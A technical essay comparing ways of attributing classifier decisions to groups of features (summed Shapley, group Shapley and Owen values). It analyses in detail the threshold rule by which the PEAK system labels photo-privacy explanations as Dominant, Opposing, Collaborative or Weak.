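In voting theory, *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) gives a general formula for merging voters into a bloc when a decision needs the consent of all $n$ voters. Each voter has a power of $1/n$, and a bloc of $k$ voters has a power of $1/(n-k+1)$. With five voters, a bloc of four has a power of 1/2, while the separate powers of its members add up to 4/5. The four lose power by merging because they then have one veto instead of four.

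Both rows of the table are correct Shapley calculations. Topic A gets 0.8 if we count necessary features and 0.5 if we count necessary topics. But a reader who sees 0.8 and 0.2 might think B is a minor influence, even though the output would be 0 without it.

### When the two methods agree

Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same result under two conditions. One is that the model is additive across topics, meaning that its output is a sum of separate terms, $f(x) = f_A(x_A) + f_B(x_B) + \dots$, each of which uses the features of only one topic. The other is that the topics are statistically independent, so that knowing the features in one reveals nothing about those in another. Then

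$$\phi_A^{\text{sum}} = \phi_A^{\text{group}} = f_A(x_A) - \mathbb{E}[f_A(X_A)]$$

where the last term is the average of $f_A$ over the population.

The reason is that learning a feature of A can then change only the expected value of A's term. The other terms don't use the feature, and it carries no information about the features they do use. As A's features become known, the expected value of $f_A$ goes from its average to its actual value. The total change is the same whether the features are learned together or one at a time, in any order, with features of other topics in between.

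Jullum and colleagues use conditional averaging. With independent averaging, additivity alone is enough, because the known features don't affect how the method fills in the others.

With conditional averaging, summing feature contributions and treating topics as players can give different results when topics are correlated, even for a very simple model. Suppose three features are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal chance. The model outputs one of them and ignores the other two. When all three are 1, whichever feature is added first raises the expected output from the baseline of 1/2 to 1. Each feature is equally likely to be added first, so each contributes 1/6. If topic A contains two of the features and topic B the third, summing gives 1/3 for A and 1/6 for B, while treating the topics as players gives 1/4 for each.

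The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model can violate them and still get the same result from both methods. A different form of the Shapley value shows why. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, work with dividends. The dividend of a set of features, $\Delta(S)$, is the extra output that the set produces beyond what its smaller subsets already produce. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the features in the set:

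$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{\Delta(S)}{|S|}$$

If we then add up the features' values, a topic's share of a dividend is proportional to the number of its features in the set. If topics are the players, every topic with a feature in the set gets an equal share. The two methods give the same result whenever each of these topics has the same number of features in the set. For example, an interaction between one feature of A and one feature of B makes the model non-additive, but each topic gets half of it under either method. In the five-feature example, the only dividend belongs to the set of all five features, so A gets 4/5 of it if we add up the features' values and 1/2 if topics are the players.

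Jullum and colleagues tested how far the two methods diverge in simulations with ten normally distributed features. They split the features into either five pairs or three groups with four, four and two features, and set the correlation between features to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. They used linear models and models built from cosines, each with no interactions, interactions within groups or interactions between groups. For each setting, they took 100 test cases and averaged the absolute difference between the two methods over the groups.

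In the linear family, interactions between groups made no visible difference. This fits the argument from dividends, because each interaction was a product of two features from different groups. The gap did widen as correlation rose, and it was larger with three groups than with five. Jullum and colleagues suggest that having more features per group makes the sums more variable. Another possible reason is that the three groups differ in size, while the five are all pairs.

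They then fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups. The gap stayed small as long as the groups were nearly uncorrelated. With three groups, any increase in the correlation between them widened the gap, but with five, only a strong correlation did.

In one of their results, the cosine model with interactions between groups had a large gap even though the features were uncorrelated and each interaction involved one feature from each of two groups. An exact calculation should give no gap under those conditions. The researchers estimated each average from 1,000 random draws, and the gap probably comes from that or some other numerical problem, not from a real disagreement between the methods.

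### What happens when someone regroups or recodes the features

The best argument for sums comes from research on paying for data. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) consider companies that are each paid according to the value of the training data they supply for a model. If each company counts as one player, an owner can often earn more by dividing the same data among several shell companies. Lee and colleagues therefore require that a group's value not depend on how the others are divided. They prove that adding up the individual Shapley values is the only method that meets this requirement and four standard ones.

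The same thing can happen with topics. In the five-feature example, suppose an analyst splits topic A into two topics of two features each. B's group Shapley value falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although neither B nor the classifier has changed, and the total for A's old features rises to 2/3. B's summed contribution stays at 0.2. Anyone who chooses the topics can therefore make one look weaker by splitting the others. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dimensions of Power* that scores from different groupings are not directly comparable, because changing the groups changes the game.

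There is an equally good argument for treating a group of features as one player instead of adding up their Shapley values. Many classifiers can't use a category such as a person's job type directly, so programmers replace it with several yes-or-no columns. Analysts often add up the columns' Shapley values to get the contribution of job type. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) prove in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* that treating the columns as one player gives exactly the value job type would have had if it hadn't been split, while the sum generally doesn't. Splitting job type also changes the contributions of the other features, and treating the columns as one player corrects those too.

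Amoukou and colleagues illustrate the error with a model that uses one categorical feature with three possible values and three numerical features. The sign of the categorical feature's summed contribution depended on which of two common encodings they used, and was often wrong. They found that the error could be huge in almost all of 1,000 new cases. A wrong sign is especially serious in a verbal summary because it would present a supporting influence as an opposing one.

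The five-feature example shows the same weakness of sums. If we replace A's four features with one that is present only when all four are, the classifier's answers don't change, but A's summed contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Its group Shapley value stays at 0.5. A topic's group Shapley value doesn't depend on how its own information is divided into features, whereas its summed contribution is unaffected by how the other features are grouped into topics.

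Job type has a correct value because it was one variable before anyone split it into columns. A topic such as Child usually never was a single variable, so this proof doesn't show which method is right for topics. When the features are tags, the number of words the tagger has for the same thing is largely arbitrary. I wouldn't want a topic to gain weight just from synonyms, so the group Shapley value seems the better choice for tags, provided that we use the same set of topics for every case.

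### Stability

Independent averaging runs the classifier on combinations of feature values that never occur, so the contributions can depend on its predictions for them. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* that models with nearly identical predictions on real data can have very different contributions, and that adding up the contributions within groups doesn't always solve the problem. This matters to lenders, for example, because they may retrain their models regularly and must give rejected applicants reasons in the United States.

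In a small example, three features $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each −1 or 1 with equal chance. The first two are always equal and form topic A. The third is independent of them and forms topic B. One model outputs $x_2x_3$, and another outputs $x_2x_3 + 3(1 - x_1x_2)x_3$. In real data $x_1x_2$ is always 1, so the extra term is always zero and both models give the same output.

Suppose all three features are 1. Both models output 1, and both have a baseline of 0. With independent averaging, A's summed contribution is +0.5 for the first model but −0.5 for the second. The group Shapley value is +0.5 for both, because the calculation always reveals or hides $x_1$ and $x_2$ together and so never runs either model on an impossible combination.

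Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that when the groups are independent of one another, group Shapley values are stable in this sense, and independent and conditional averaging give the same result. They therefore group features by statistical dependence. Topics chosen by meaning may not be independent, since themes such as People and Fashion can easily appear in the same photos.

### Cancellation inside a topic

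Summing the contributions within a topic can hide a conflict between its features. Suppose a lender's model has a topic called Employment, in which a high salary contributes +0.5 and a very short time in the job contributes −0.5. The sum is zero, as it would be for a topic the model doesn't use, so Employment disappears from the summary. If the only other topic contributes +0.2, its share is 100% when calculated from the topic totals, but 17% (0.2 out of 1.2) when calculated from the absolute contributions of the individual features.

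The group Shapley value doesn't prevent this. If the model is additive across topics and the topics are independent, the group Shapley value is also zero, by Jullum and colleagues' theorem.

The car-insurance example from Jullum and colleagues may contain a case of this. The data cover 10,302 customers and 23 features, and a random forest of 500 trees predicts whether a customer will make a claim. The average predicted chance is 27.3%. They calculated group Shapley values for Personal Information, Track Record and Car Information, which takes four terms per group instead of about 4.2 million per feature. They didn't calculate the sums of the individual features' Shapley values for comparison.

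For the first of four example drivers, a single mother of four, Personal Information raises the predicted risk most. For a 37-year-old father with a revoked licence and ten points on his driving record, Track Record raises the risk considerably. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, Personal Information lowers the risk, while Track Record and, to some extent, Car Information raise it. For a 50-year-old woman with a minivan and no previous claims, Personal Information, Track Record and Car Information all lower it.

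The last driver travels 42 miles to work. Jullum and colleagues cite the single mother's 27-mile commute as a reason for her higher risk, so the longer commute probably raises this woman's risk too. If so, other personal details outweigh it, and readers can't see that conflict from the one negative number for Personal Information.

A simple remedy is to report a topic's positive and negative contributions separately. Employment would then appear as +0.5 and −0.5 instead of summing to zero. This isn't possible in PEAK, whose classifier receives one score per topic. If "baby" and "fun" are evidence for different classes, the topic score combines them before the forest makes its decision.

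Neither adding up the Shapley values of a topic's features nor merging the features into one player shows whether they depend on each other. Kępczyński and Skibski give an example with four players, where A and B together produce one unit and C and D together produce another. Under both methods, the pair A and B and the pair A and C each get a value of 1. Yet removing A and B destroys one unit, while removing A and C destroys both. Their Union Shapley value counts each dividend only once for a group, which gives 1/2 to A and B and 1 to A and C. But these values don't generally add up to the total. The pairs A and B, and C and D, get 1/2 each although the four players produce two units, so the Union Shapley value can't replace the other methods in an additive explanation.

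An older approach merges one group and keeps the other players separate. Flores, Molina and Tejada (2014), in *The Shapley Group Value*, use it to study whether players gain by acting as a unit, and apply it to finding the key members of a terrorist network. Jullum and colleagues instead merge every group, which lets them compare topics with topics.

### Owen values

Group Shapley values do not assign credit to individual features. Owen values, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, divide each topic's total among its features. Like ordinary Shapley values, they average a feature's effect over the orders in which features can be added, but they include only orders where each topic's features are added consecutively.

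In the five-feature example, A's four features are together in 48 of the 120 orders. B's feature comes last in half of these, so its Owen value is 1/2. The other half of the credit goes equally to A's features, 1/8 each. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the Owen values of a topic's features always add up to the topic's group Shapley value, so a summary can report the topic's total and still list each feature's contribution.

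Owen values also need much less computation than ordinary Shapley values when there are many features. The number of sets to consider grows exponentially with the number of topics plus the number of features in the topic concerned. With 50 features split evenly into five topics, there are on the order of $2^{15}$ sets, or about 33,000, instead of $2^{50}$.

Several recent methods use this two-level structure. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) applies it to networks that change over time, so that the contributions of an event's features add up to the event's contribution. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) forecasts electricity demand partly from demand on the previous seven days. It treats past demand as one player alongside the other inputs, then divides its contribution among the seven days. *Owen-based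 Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) extends the idea to several levels, from large image regions down to single pixels. A topic summary could likewise go from a broad theme to narrower topics and then to tags.

Owen values can also reveal cancellation within a topic, since a topic that totals zero may have members with values of +0.5 and −0.5. However, the members' values depend on the grouping. All five features in the example are equally necessary, but B's feature gets four times as much credit as each of A's. Naudot and colleagues list this as a violation of symmetry, the principle that features with identical effects should get identical credit. Someone who sees only the tags and their Owen values could conclude that B's tag was the most important, when it got more credit only because it was alone in its topic.

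## How does a rule decide that an influence is dominant, collaborative or opposing?

Once every topic has a single signed contribution, a program can summarize the contributions in a sentence. PEAK does this with a fixed rule that turns the contributions into shares and then applies three tests in order. A photo is labeled Dominant, Opposing or Collaborative according to the first test it passes, or Weak if it fails all three.

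PEAK needs several verdicts because one topic alone often can't explain a privacy decision. *Can We Explain Privacy?* (Aycı, Özgür and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two photos of the same child. People might consider the photo of her at home with her parents private and the photo of her on stage in a school performance public. Highlighting the child wouldn't explain either label, because the photos differ in what appears with her.

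### From contributions to shares

Aycı's thesis gives an example of TreeExplainer's output. The baseline is 0.5, and the forest gives the photo a 0.875 probability of belonging to one of the classes. Only three topics are associated with the photo, and they contribute 0.09, 0.03 and 0.02. PEAK then drops the other topics, although they account for the rest of the difference between 0.5 and 0.875.

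A topic counts as associated with a photo if the photo's score for that topic is high enough. Aycı and colleagues also describe removing topics whose contributions fall below a threshold, but they don't give a figure for either cut-off. The full PEAK algorithm includes only the association filter, so small contributions seem to stay in the calculation even when the user never sees them. Filtering by association also removes topics that are absent from the photo, even if the decision depended on their absence, such as the photo being unrelated to the topic Outside.

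PEAK then divides each remaining contribution by the sum of their sizes. If $A$ is the set of topics associated with the photo and $\phi_t$ is the contribution of topic $t$, the result is

$$s_t = \frac{\phi_t}{\sum_{u \in A} |\phi_u|}$$

The size of $s_t$ is the topic's share, and its sign shows which class the topic supports. In the thesis example, the three contributions add up to 0.14, so the shares are about 0.64, 0.21 and 0.14.

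Dividing by the sum of the sizes keeps contributions with opposite signs from cancelling, as they would in a plain sum. If two topics contribute +0.20 and −0.18, the sum of the sizes is 0.38, which gives +0.53 and −0.47. The plain sum is 0.02, which would give 10 and −9.

Using shares also lets PEAK apply the same thresholds to every photo, but shares don't show how far the topics moved the prediction. Contributions of 0.009, 0.003 and 0.002 give the same shares as the thesis example but move the prediction only a tenth as far. A topic can therefore be Dominant even if it had little effect on the probability.

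### The three tests

Ayci and colleagues apply the tests in this order:

1. The photo is Dominant if one topic has a share of at least 0.7.
2. If not, it is Opposing if each class has at least one supporting topic with a share of at least 0.2.
3. If not, it is Collaborative if the topics supporting one class have shares totalling at least 0.8.
4. If it passes none of these tests, it is Weak.

The table applies the rule to four invented photos. A plus sign means the topic supports private, and a minus sign means it supports public.

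| Signed shares | Largest share (private, public) | Total share (private, public) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.80, +0.10, −0.07, +0.03 | 0.80, 0.07 | 0.93, 0.07 | Dominant |
| +0.40, −0.50, +0.10 | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | Opposing |
| +0.40, +0.30, +0.20, −0.10 | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.10 | Collaborative |
| +0.40, +0.30, −0.15, −0.15 | 0.40, 0.15 | 0.70, 0.30 | Weak |

The Dominant photo passes the first test because one topic has a share of 0.80, so the rule stops there. In the Opposing photo, no topic reaches 0.7, but each class has a topic above 0.2. The Collaborative photo has only one topic that supports public, and its share of 0.10 is too small to make the photo Opposing. The topics for private total 0.90, which is enough for the third test. The Weak photo fails every test because its largest share is 0.40, neither of the topics for public reaches 0.2, and the topics for private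 total only 0.70.

In the Opposing photo, the influences on the two sides are exactly equal. These topics therefore can't explain why the classifier chose one class over the other. If the baseline is 0.5, the topics that PEAK dropped must have determined the choice.

### What the tests measure

To be Dominant, a topic needs a share of at least 0.7, so it must contribute at least 2.3 times as much as all the other topics combined. In Aycı's example of a Dominant photo, the topic Child contributes 8.6 times as much as the next topic. If four topics tied for second at that same ratio, Child's share would be 8.6/12.6, or 0.68, and the photo would not be Dominant.

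Ayci and colleagues describe the contributions in an Opposing photo as comparable in size, or "almost equal" in an earlier draft of their paper. The test is looser than either description, because a photo with shares of +0.65, −0.20 and +0.15 counts as Opposing even though the largest topic for one class contributes more than three times as much as the only topic for the other.

The order of the tests matters when a photo meets more than one definition. If a photo's topics have shares of +0.75 and −0.25, each class has a topic with a share above 0.2 in magnitude, but the photo is Dominant because that test comes first. In the earlier draft, separate procedures searched the collection for photos with a dominant topic and photos with conflicting topics, so this photo would have been in both sets. The later version puts each photo in only one category, so this photo's explanation omits the topic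 with a quarter of the total share.

The order of the tests for Opposing and Collaborative hardly matters, because their thresholds add up to 1. If the topics for one class total at least 0.8, the topics for the other total at most 0.2. A photo could therefore pass both tests only if a single topic for the other class had a share of exactly 0.2.

The name Weak is misleading. Ayci and colleagues describe a Weak photo as one that belongs to many topics with minor contributions. But the rule classifies a photo as Collaborative if it has ten topics that all support private with shares of 0.10 each. A photo with shares of +0.65, −0.18 and −0.17 is Weak, even though one topic is almost large enough to be Dominant.

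In a Weak photo, neither class can have a total of 0.8 or more, so both must have more than 0.2. One of them must also have no single topic that reaches 0.2, or the photo would be Opposing. The evidence for that class must therefore be scattered across at least two small topics, so a photo with only two associated topics can never be Weak. A photo with only one is always Dominant, because that topic's share is 1.

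The rule needs only a signed contribution for each topic, so it could also summarise other classifiers. The result would then depend on how the program combines the contributions of individual features. In the earlier example of five necessary features, adding up the Shapley values gives topic A a share of 0.8, so the case is Dominant and the explanation would mention only A. Treating each topic as one player gives A and B 0.5 each, so the case is Collaborative and the explanation would mention both.

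### What users see

PEAK draws each topic in the explanation as a labelled circle around the tags it shares with the photo. In one early example, the whole explanation for a public photo is a circle named Business containing the single tag "sign". A short sentence accompanies the circles. Aycı combined pictures with text partly because earlier research by Szymanski and colleagues suggested that this helps people without technical knowledge.

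The verdict determines the form of the sentence and which topics appear.

| Verdict | Topics in the explanation | Form of the sentence | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | The dominant topic | Private or public because of x | Private: Child |
| Opposing | Every topic with a share of at least 0.2 | Even though x, also y | Public: Design against Child |
| Collaborative | The three largest topics on the side that totals at least 0.8 | Private or public because of x, y and z | Private: People, Fashion and Room |
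| Weak | The three largest topics overall | Even though x, also y | Private: People against Business and Seaside |

For a Dominant photo, the sentence gives the class and then the reason, "it is related to the topic x with the specific tags". In an early version of the Child example, the tags include "child", "fun", "son", "happiness" and "family". The sentence for a Collaborative photo is the same except that it lists more topics. A Collaborative photo may have only two topics to list, for example if the shares are +0.60 and +0.40, or it may have many more than three. If ten topics have equal shares and all support private, the three in the explanation account for only 30% of the total.

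Neither of these sentences mentions topics that support the other class. Such topics can make up to 30% of the total in a Dominant photo and up to 20% in a Collaborative one. A user who sees People, Fashion and Room can't tell whether every topic supported private or a smaller one supported public.

The sentence for an Opposing photo begins with the topic that signals the class that was not chosen. For the photo with Design and Child, it begins "Even though it is related to the topic Child", adds that Child signals the private class, and then explains that the photo is public because "it is also related to the topic Design". Design's contribution is larger than Child's. Since every topic with a share of at least 0.2 appears, the explanation usually has between two and four topics. It can have five only if each has a share of exactly 0.2.

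For an Opposing photo, the text adds to the picture by showing which class each topic supports, although Ayci and colleagues describe the text as a supplement that adds no information.

The statement that Child "signals the private class" makes sense only as a description of how the topic influenced the decision on this photo, not as a claim that the topic always counts towards private. A topic can be associated with photos of both classes. Aycı and colleagues report that Performance, for example, is associated with 35% of private photos and 30% of public ones, and Competition with 37% and 25%.

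In another published example, Art outweighs People in a public photo. Aycı and colleagues suggest that something private can become public when it appears in a public space. The contributions show only that Art counted for more than People, though the interpretation may be a good one. The researchers note that their method doesn't yet distinguish between kinds of topic, such as those about location (Nature and Room) and those that indicate public spaces (Competition and Performance). With that distinction, PEAK could describe a private subject in a public setting instead of just naming two opposing topics.

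A Weak photo gets the same kind of sentence as an Opposing one. In the published example, the photo is related to Business and Seaside, which support the label public, but also to People, and "for that reason" it is private. Users see only the circles and the sentence, not the name "Weak", so they can't tell from the wording that PEAK found no clear pattern.

The sentence doesn't suit every Weak photo either. Suppose the shares are +0.30, +0.25, +0.20, −0.13 and −0.12. The topics supporting private total 0.75, just short of the threshold for Collaborative, and neither topic supporting public reaches 0.2, so the photo is Weak. Its three largest topics all support private, so none of them can follow "Even though". Ayci and colleagues don't explain what PEAK writes for such a photo.

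### What other software receives

Aycı designed PEAK to give other software only the category, without the circles or the sentence, reasoning that the software needs no other information. In the thesis, that software is PURE, a privacy assistant by the same researchers, which normally leaves a decision to the user when it is uncertain. PEAK gives PURE the category along with its private or public label and the most important topics.

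Users therefore see the topics without the name of the verdict, while a program can use the name alone. This matters most for Weak photos, because a program can treat them more cautiously than Opposing ones, but a user sees the same form of sentence for both.

### A problem with the minus signs

The paper and the thesis give the rule as pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps. The program sorts the topics by share, from largest to smallest, and tests whether the first is Dominant. If it isn't, the program goes through the topics one by one. It adds the share of each topic that raises the prediction to a running total, and if that share is at least 0.2, it also puts the topic on a list of large supporting topics. It keeps a separate total and list for topics that lower the prediction.

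For the Collaborative photo in the worked cases, the program would finish with a total of 0.90 and three large topics on the raising side, and a total of 0.10 and no large topics on the lowering side. The photo is Collaborative because 0.90 is above 0.8, and it is not Opposing because the lowering side has no large topics.

However, the pseudocode as printed doesn't produce these numbers. It divides each contribution by the sum of the sizes but never removes the minus sign, so the topic on the lowering side adds −0.10 to that side's total. The verdict for the Collaborative photo stays the same, but the verdict for the Opposing photo, whose shares are +0.40, −0.50 and +0.10, changes. Because −0.50 is less than the required 0.2, the list of large topics on the lowering side stays empty. The photo also fails the test for Collaborative, with a total of 0.50 on the raising side, and is labelled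 Weak.

Taken literally, the pseudocode can't label any photo Opposing. It also can't label a photo Collaborative on the basis of topics that lower the prediction, since their total can't rise above zero. The test for Dominant has the same fault. The program sorts signed numbers from largest to smallest and tests only the first topic, so it misses a topic with −0.90, which goes to the end.

All these problems disappear if the program uses the sizes of the shares and keeps the signs only to tell the two sides apart. The researchers report that 15% of the training photos are Opposing, which would be impossible if the program compared negative numbers with the thresholds. The published explanation for Design and Child also supports this reading, since it names a large topic on each side. The error is therefore probably in the printed pseudocode and not in the program that produced the results.

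In the paper's pseudocode, some thresholds require a share above the limit and others accept a share equal to it. Aycı's thesis fixes this smaller inconsistency by accepting equality everywhere, but the minus signs remain.

The published accounts are also unclear about which class a plus sign stands for. In their earlier draft, Ayci and colleagues write that People, Fashion and Room push the prediction higher in a private photo, and that Art/Vintage does so in a public one. This suggests that a plus sign stands for whichever class the classifier predicted. But the pseudocode treats topics that raise the prediction and topics that lower it equally, which makes more sense if a plus sign always stands for the same class.

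When the rule uses sizes, the choice of class doesn't affect the verdict. The probabilities of private and public add up to 1, so a topic that raises one by 0.09 lowers the other by 0.09. Switching classes therefore reverses every sign but leaves the shares unchanged, and the three tests treat both sides the same way.

### Where the categories came from

Ayci and colleagues found the first three categories through "extensive manual work", by examining how topics contributed to decisions. They then put the remaining photos in a fourth category. They don't explain why they chose 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8. The thresholds seem to reflect their judgement of when a topic should be called dominant, or when a disagreement is large enough to mention.

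The categories changed as the work developed. In *Can We Explain Privacy?*, Aycı and colleagues list three possibilities: a single topic that defines the classification, several topics that each contribute a little, and combinations of various topics. The earlier draft of the PEAK paper has all four categories but calls Opposing "Conflicting" and Weak "Vague". "Vague" is arguably the better name, since the contributions in a Weak photo need not be small. The researchers suggest using clustering to look for distinct groups among the Weak photos, so they don't seem to regard the category as a single pattern.

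### How common each verdict is

Ayci and colleagues report how often each verdict occurs among the training photos:

| Verdict | Public (%) | Private (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Opposing | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Collaborative | 30 | 32 | 62 |
| Weak | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The percentages add up to 99 because of rounding. Of the 27,000 training photos, about 16,700 are Collaborative and about 3,500 are Dominant, so an explanation that always named one decisive topic would suit only about one photo in eight by PEAK's own standard. Public and private photos are split fairly evenly, although Dominant photos are more often private and Opposing photos are more often public.

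Dominant and Collaborative photos make up 75% of the training set, so three out of four explanations mention no topic that supports the other class. Some of those photos may have had no such topic, but the frequencies don't show how many.

A photo can easily count as Collaborative because the rule doesn't require a minimum contribution from each topic and accepts any number of topics, as long as enough of them support the same class. For example, a photo with two topics that support the same class is always Collaborative unless one of them is Dominant. A high frequency of Collaborative photos therefore doesn't show that most decisions are based on three or more substantial reasons.

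These figures may not hold for new photos. A random forest tends to be more confident about photos it has already learned from, which could make their topics seem to agree more. There is some evidence of a difference among the photos that PURE was uncertain about. In the training set, 37% of these were Collaborative and private and 11% were Dominant and private, compared with 25% and 7% in the test set.

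## How much depends on the thresholds?

Ayci and colleagues use thresholds of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8, and they don't report how other values would change the verdicts. Their rule is simple enough that many of the consequences can be worked out by hand, as in the examples below. Most of these use invented photos, so they show what the rule can do but not how often it does so. As before, a plus sign means that a topic supports private and a minus sign means that it supports public. The rule compares the sizes of the shares with the thresholds, ignoring their signs.

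### When an opposing topic disappears

If a photo's two topics have shares of +0.70 and −0.30, the photo is Dominant and the explanation names only the first topic. If the shares are +0.69 and −0.31, the photo is Opposing and the explanation names both. A change of 0.01 in each share can therefore determine whether the user sees any evidence for the other class. Under the paper's pseudocode, which requires a share above 0.7, the first photo would also be Opposing.

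When a photo has only two topics and they disagree, the 0.2 threshold never matters, because either the larger topic's share reaches 0.7 and the photo is Dominant, or the smaller one's is above 0.3 and the photo is Opposing. With a third topic, an opposing share below 0.3 can be enough to make the photo Opposing. For example, shares of +0.40, +0.35 and −0.25 make a photo Opposing, while +0.75 and −0.25 make it Dominant, although the evidence for public is a quarter of the total in both.

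The rule can also include a relatively minor opposing topic for one photo and omit a more important one for another. It includes the opposing topic in a photo with shares of +0.69, +0.11 and −0.20, where the largest share is 3.5 times as large as the opposing one. It omits the opposing topic in the photo with +0.70 and −0.30, where the largest share is only 2.3 times as large.

Extra evidence for one class can bring the other class into the explanation. Suppose two topics contribute +0.070 and −0.030, which makes the photo Dominant. If a third topic adds +0.001, the first topic's share falls from 0.700 to 0.693 and the photo becomes Opposing. A topic with such a small contribution counts only if it is associated with the photo strongly enough, and Ayci and colleagues don't state the cut-off.

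This cut-off also matters because it determines how many topics divide the total. Suppose a photo has $k$ associated topics and every way of dividing the total among them is equally likely. For a threshold $t$ above one half, the chance that some topic reaches it is $k(1-t)^{k-1}$.

| Associated topics | Dominant at 0.6 | Dominant at 0.7 | Dominant at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
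| 3 | 48% | 27% | 12% |
| 5 | 13% | 4% | 1% |

Real contributions won't follow this pattern, but it gives a rough idea of the size of the effects. With three topics, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 nearly doubles the number of Dominant photos. Adding two topics while keeping the threshold at 0.7 cuts the number by a factor of almost seven.

### What Weak means

Every Weak photo has evidence for both classes, but individual topics can still have large effects. Suppose one topic contributes +0.24 and two others contribute −0.06 each. Their shares are +0.67, −0.17 and −0.17, so the photo is Weak even though the first topic alone raises the probability of private by 24 percentage points.

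If the two smaller topics were merged into one with the same total, the shares would be +0.67 and −0.33 and the photo would be Opposing. The verdict can therefore depend on the topic model, since a photo may be Weak when Garden and Nature are separate topics but Opposing when they are combined.

The pseudocode goes through "the first N topics" in the sorted list. Ayci and colleagues elsewhere use N for all the topics PEAK has found, so the program probably counts every topic. If N were smaller, a photo could also be Weak because some of its topics weren't counted. With N at 5, for example, a photo with ten topics that each have a share of +0.10 would reach a total of only 0.50, so it would be Weak instead of Collaborative. This would fit Ayci and colleagues' description of Weak photos.

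### Small effects with large shares

Because shares are relative, a photo whose only two associated topics contribute +0.004 and +0.001 is Dominant, although together they moved the probability by only half a percentage point. The leading topic in the Weak photo above has 60 times the effect of this photo's leading topic. But a user would see "because" for the Dominant photo and "even though" for the Weak one, and would probably think the Dominant photo was the clearer case.

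Removing topics whose contributions fall below some threshold, as Aycı and colleagues described, can hide opposition. For example, a photo with contributions of +0.0345, −0.0080 and −0.0075 is Weak. If PEAK ignored contributions smaller than 0.01 in size, both opposing topics would be removed and the remaining one would have a share of 1, making the photo Dominant. It would be safer to apply the threshold to the sum of the sizes and to tell the user when the photo's topics had little effect, a situation for which PEAK has no verdict.

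### When absent topics decide the case

In the example from Aycı's thesis, the prediction is 0.375 away from the baseline. The three topics present in the photo, which are the only evidence PEAK uses, contribute 0.14 of this, or 37%. The other 0.235 comes from topics that the photo doesn't have.

The photo is Collaborative, with shares of 0.64, 0.21 and 0.14. If PEAK also counted the absent topics, the largest topic's share would fall from 0.64 to 0.24 or less. It could be below 0.24 because absent topics that pull in different directions would add more to the sum of the sizes than to the movement.

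Absent topics can also outweigh the ones present and reverse the decision. Suppose the baseline probability of private is 0.50, the only associated topic is Child, which contributes +0.10, and the absent topics contribute −0.18 in total. The probability is then 0.42, so the classifier labels the photo public. Child has a share of 1 and the photo is Dominant. PEAK's sentence would give Child as the reason the photo is public, although Child made that label less likely.

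The published pseudocode doesn't prevent this mistake, even with its minus signs corrected. It takes the photo's topic contributions as input but not the classifier's label, and it never checks that the topics it names support that label. For a Dominant photo, one comparison of signs would be enough to check this.

The error is milder for an Opposing photo. Suppose Child contributes +0.10, Design −0.06 and the absent topics −0.09, so that the probability of private is 0.45. The sentence would correctly present Child as evidence for private and Design for public. But it would also suggest that Design outweighed Child, when Child's contribution was larger and the decision was public only because of the absent topics.

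Aycı and colleagues leave absent topics out to keep explanations simple. This is reasonable for photos where the absent topics only add to what the present ones already show, but the rule cannot distinguish them from photos where absent topics determined the label.

### How the method of combining features changes the verdict

In the example of five necessary features, four in topic A and one in topic B, adding up the features' Shapley values gives A a share of 0.8, so the result is Dominant. If we treat each topic as one player instead, the result is Collaborative. Changing the thresholds would make the two methods agree only if Dominant required a share above 0.8.

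The summed verdict also depends on how many features A has. If A has $k$ necessary features and B has one, A's summed share is $k/(k+1)$. Going from two features to three raises that share from 0.67 to 0.75, which changes the case from Collaborative to Dominant and removes B from the explanation. When the features are tags, one more synonym could cause this change, while A's group share would stay at 0.5.

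Splitting A into two topics of two features each removes the disagreement. The summed shares become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the group shares become one third each, so the case is Collaborative by either measure.

### Errors close to a threshold

PEAK's contributions contain no sampling error if TreeExplainer uses the training counts stored in the trees. Methods for other classifiers usually estimate contributions from random draws. *SHAP@k* (2023) gives the usual 95% confidence interval for a contribution estimated from $T$ draws:

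$$\hat\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the individual estimates. A share divides one uncertain number by a sum of uncertain numbers, so its error depends on the other topics too. For two topics with contributions of sizes $a$ and $b$, independent errors and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the margin of error on either share is approximately

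$$\frac{1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}{(a+b)^2\sqrt{T}}$$

Suppose the contributions are +0.072 and −0.028, so the first topic's share is 0.72, and $\sigma$ is 0.05. The interval lies entirely above 0.7 only after about 1,400 draws per topic. A share of 0.71 would need about 5,600. If both contributions were a tenth as large and $\sigma$ stayed the same, the share of 0.72 would need about 140,000. Verdicts based on tiny contributions are therefore also the hardest to estimate reliably.

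*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) describes StableSHAP, which keeps sampling until it has identified the most important features with a chosen probability of error. It concentrates on features whose rank is still unclear. In one example, marital status was far ahead of the other features and needed only the initial 100 samples. Sampling for a summary could likewise stop once each share is clearly above or below its threshold.

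Without such checks, rerunning an explanation can change the reasons it gives. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant whom a credit model rejects with high confidence. One SHAP run lists credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three main factors. Another run on the same model and applicant lists savings, checking account status and credit history.

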